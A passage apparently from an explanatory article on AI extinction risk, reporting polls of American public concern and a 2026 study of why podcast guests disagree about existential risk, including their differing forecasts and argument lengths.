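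Polls suggest that blunt language does not put most people off. In 2023 the research organisation Rethink Priorities found that 59 per cent of American adults agreed with the extinction statement and 26 per cent disagreed. In an October 2025 survey of 2,000 American adults, a combined 64 per cent thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI, either ever or until it is proven safe and controllable. Only 5 per cent favoured fast development without regulation. The Future of Life Institute commissioned that survey and also organised the call for a prohibition.

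People can also agree with a sentence in a poll without being afraid. YouGov found in April 2023 that 46 per cent of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race. By mid-2025 the figure was 43 per cent, so two years of public warnings had not produced a lasting rise. This doesn't show that the warnings failed, because nobody can know what the figure would have been without them.

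Much of the disagreement among experts would remain if they all spoke plainly. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the arguments of guests on a popular technology podcast into their premises. Speakers who disagreed about existential risk differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect. Yann LeCun, who thinks people overstate the danger, and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks nobody can control superintelligence permanently, both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how quickly AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure.

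The podcast's guests all reached a large audience, so the study offers little evidence about people who aren't invited to speak. But Koçak and colleagues found that pessimists supported their conclusions with slightly more premises than optimists did, an average of 5.85 against 5.47. They suggest that pessimists may have felt obliged to argue at greater length. The speakers also left about 40 per cent of their definitions unstated, so a listener would often have had to ask what they meant.
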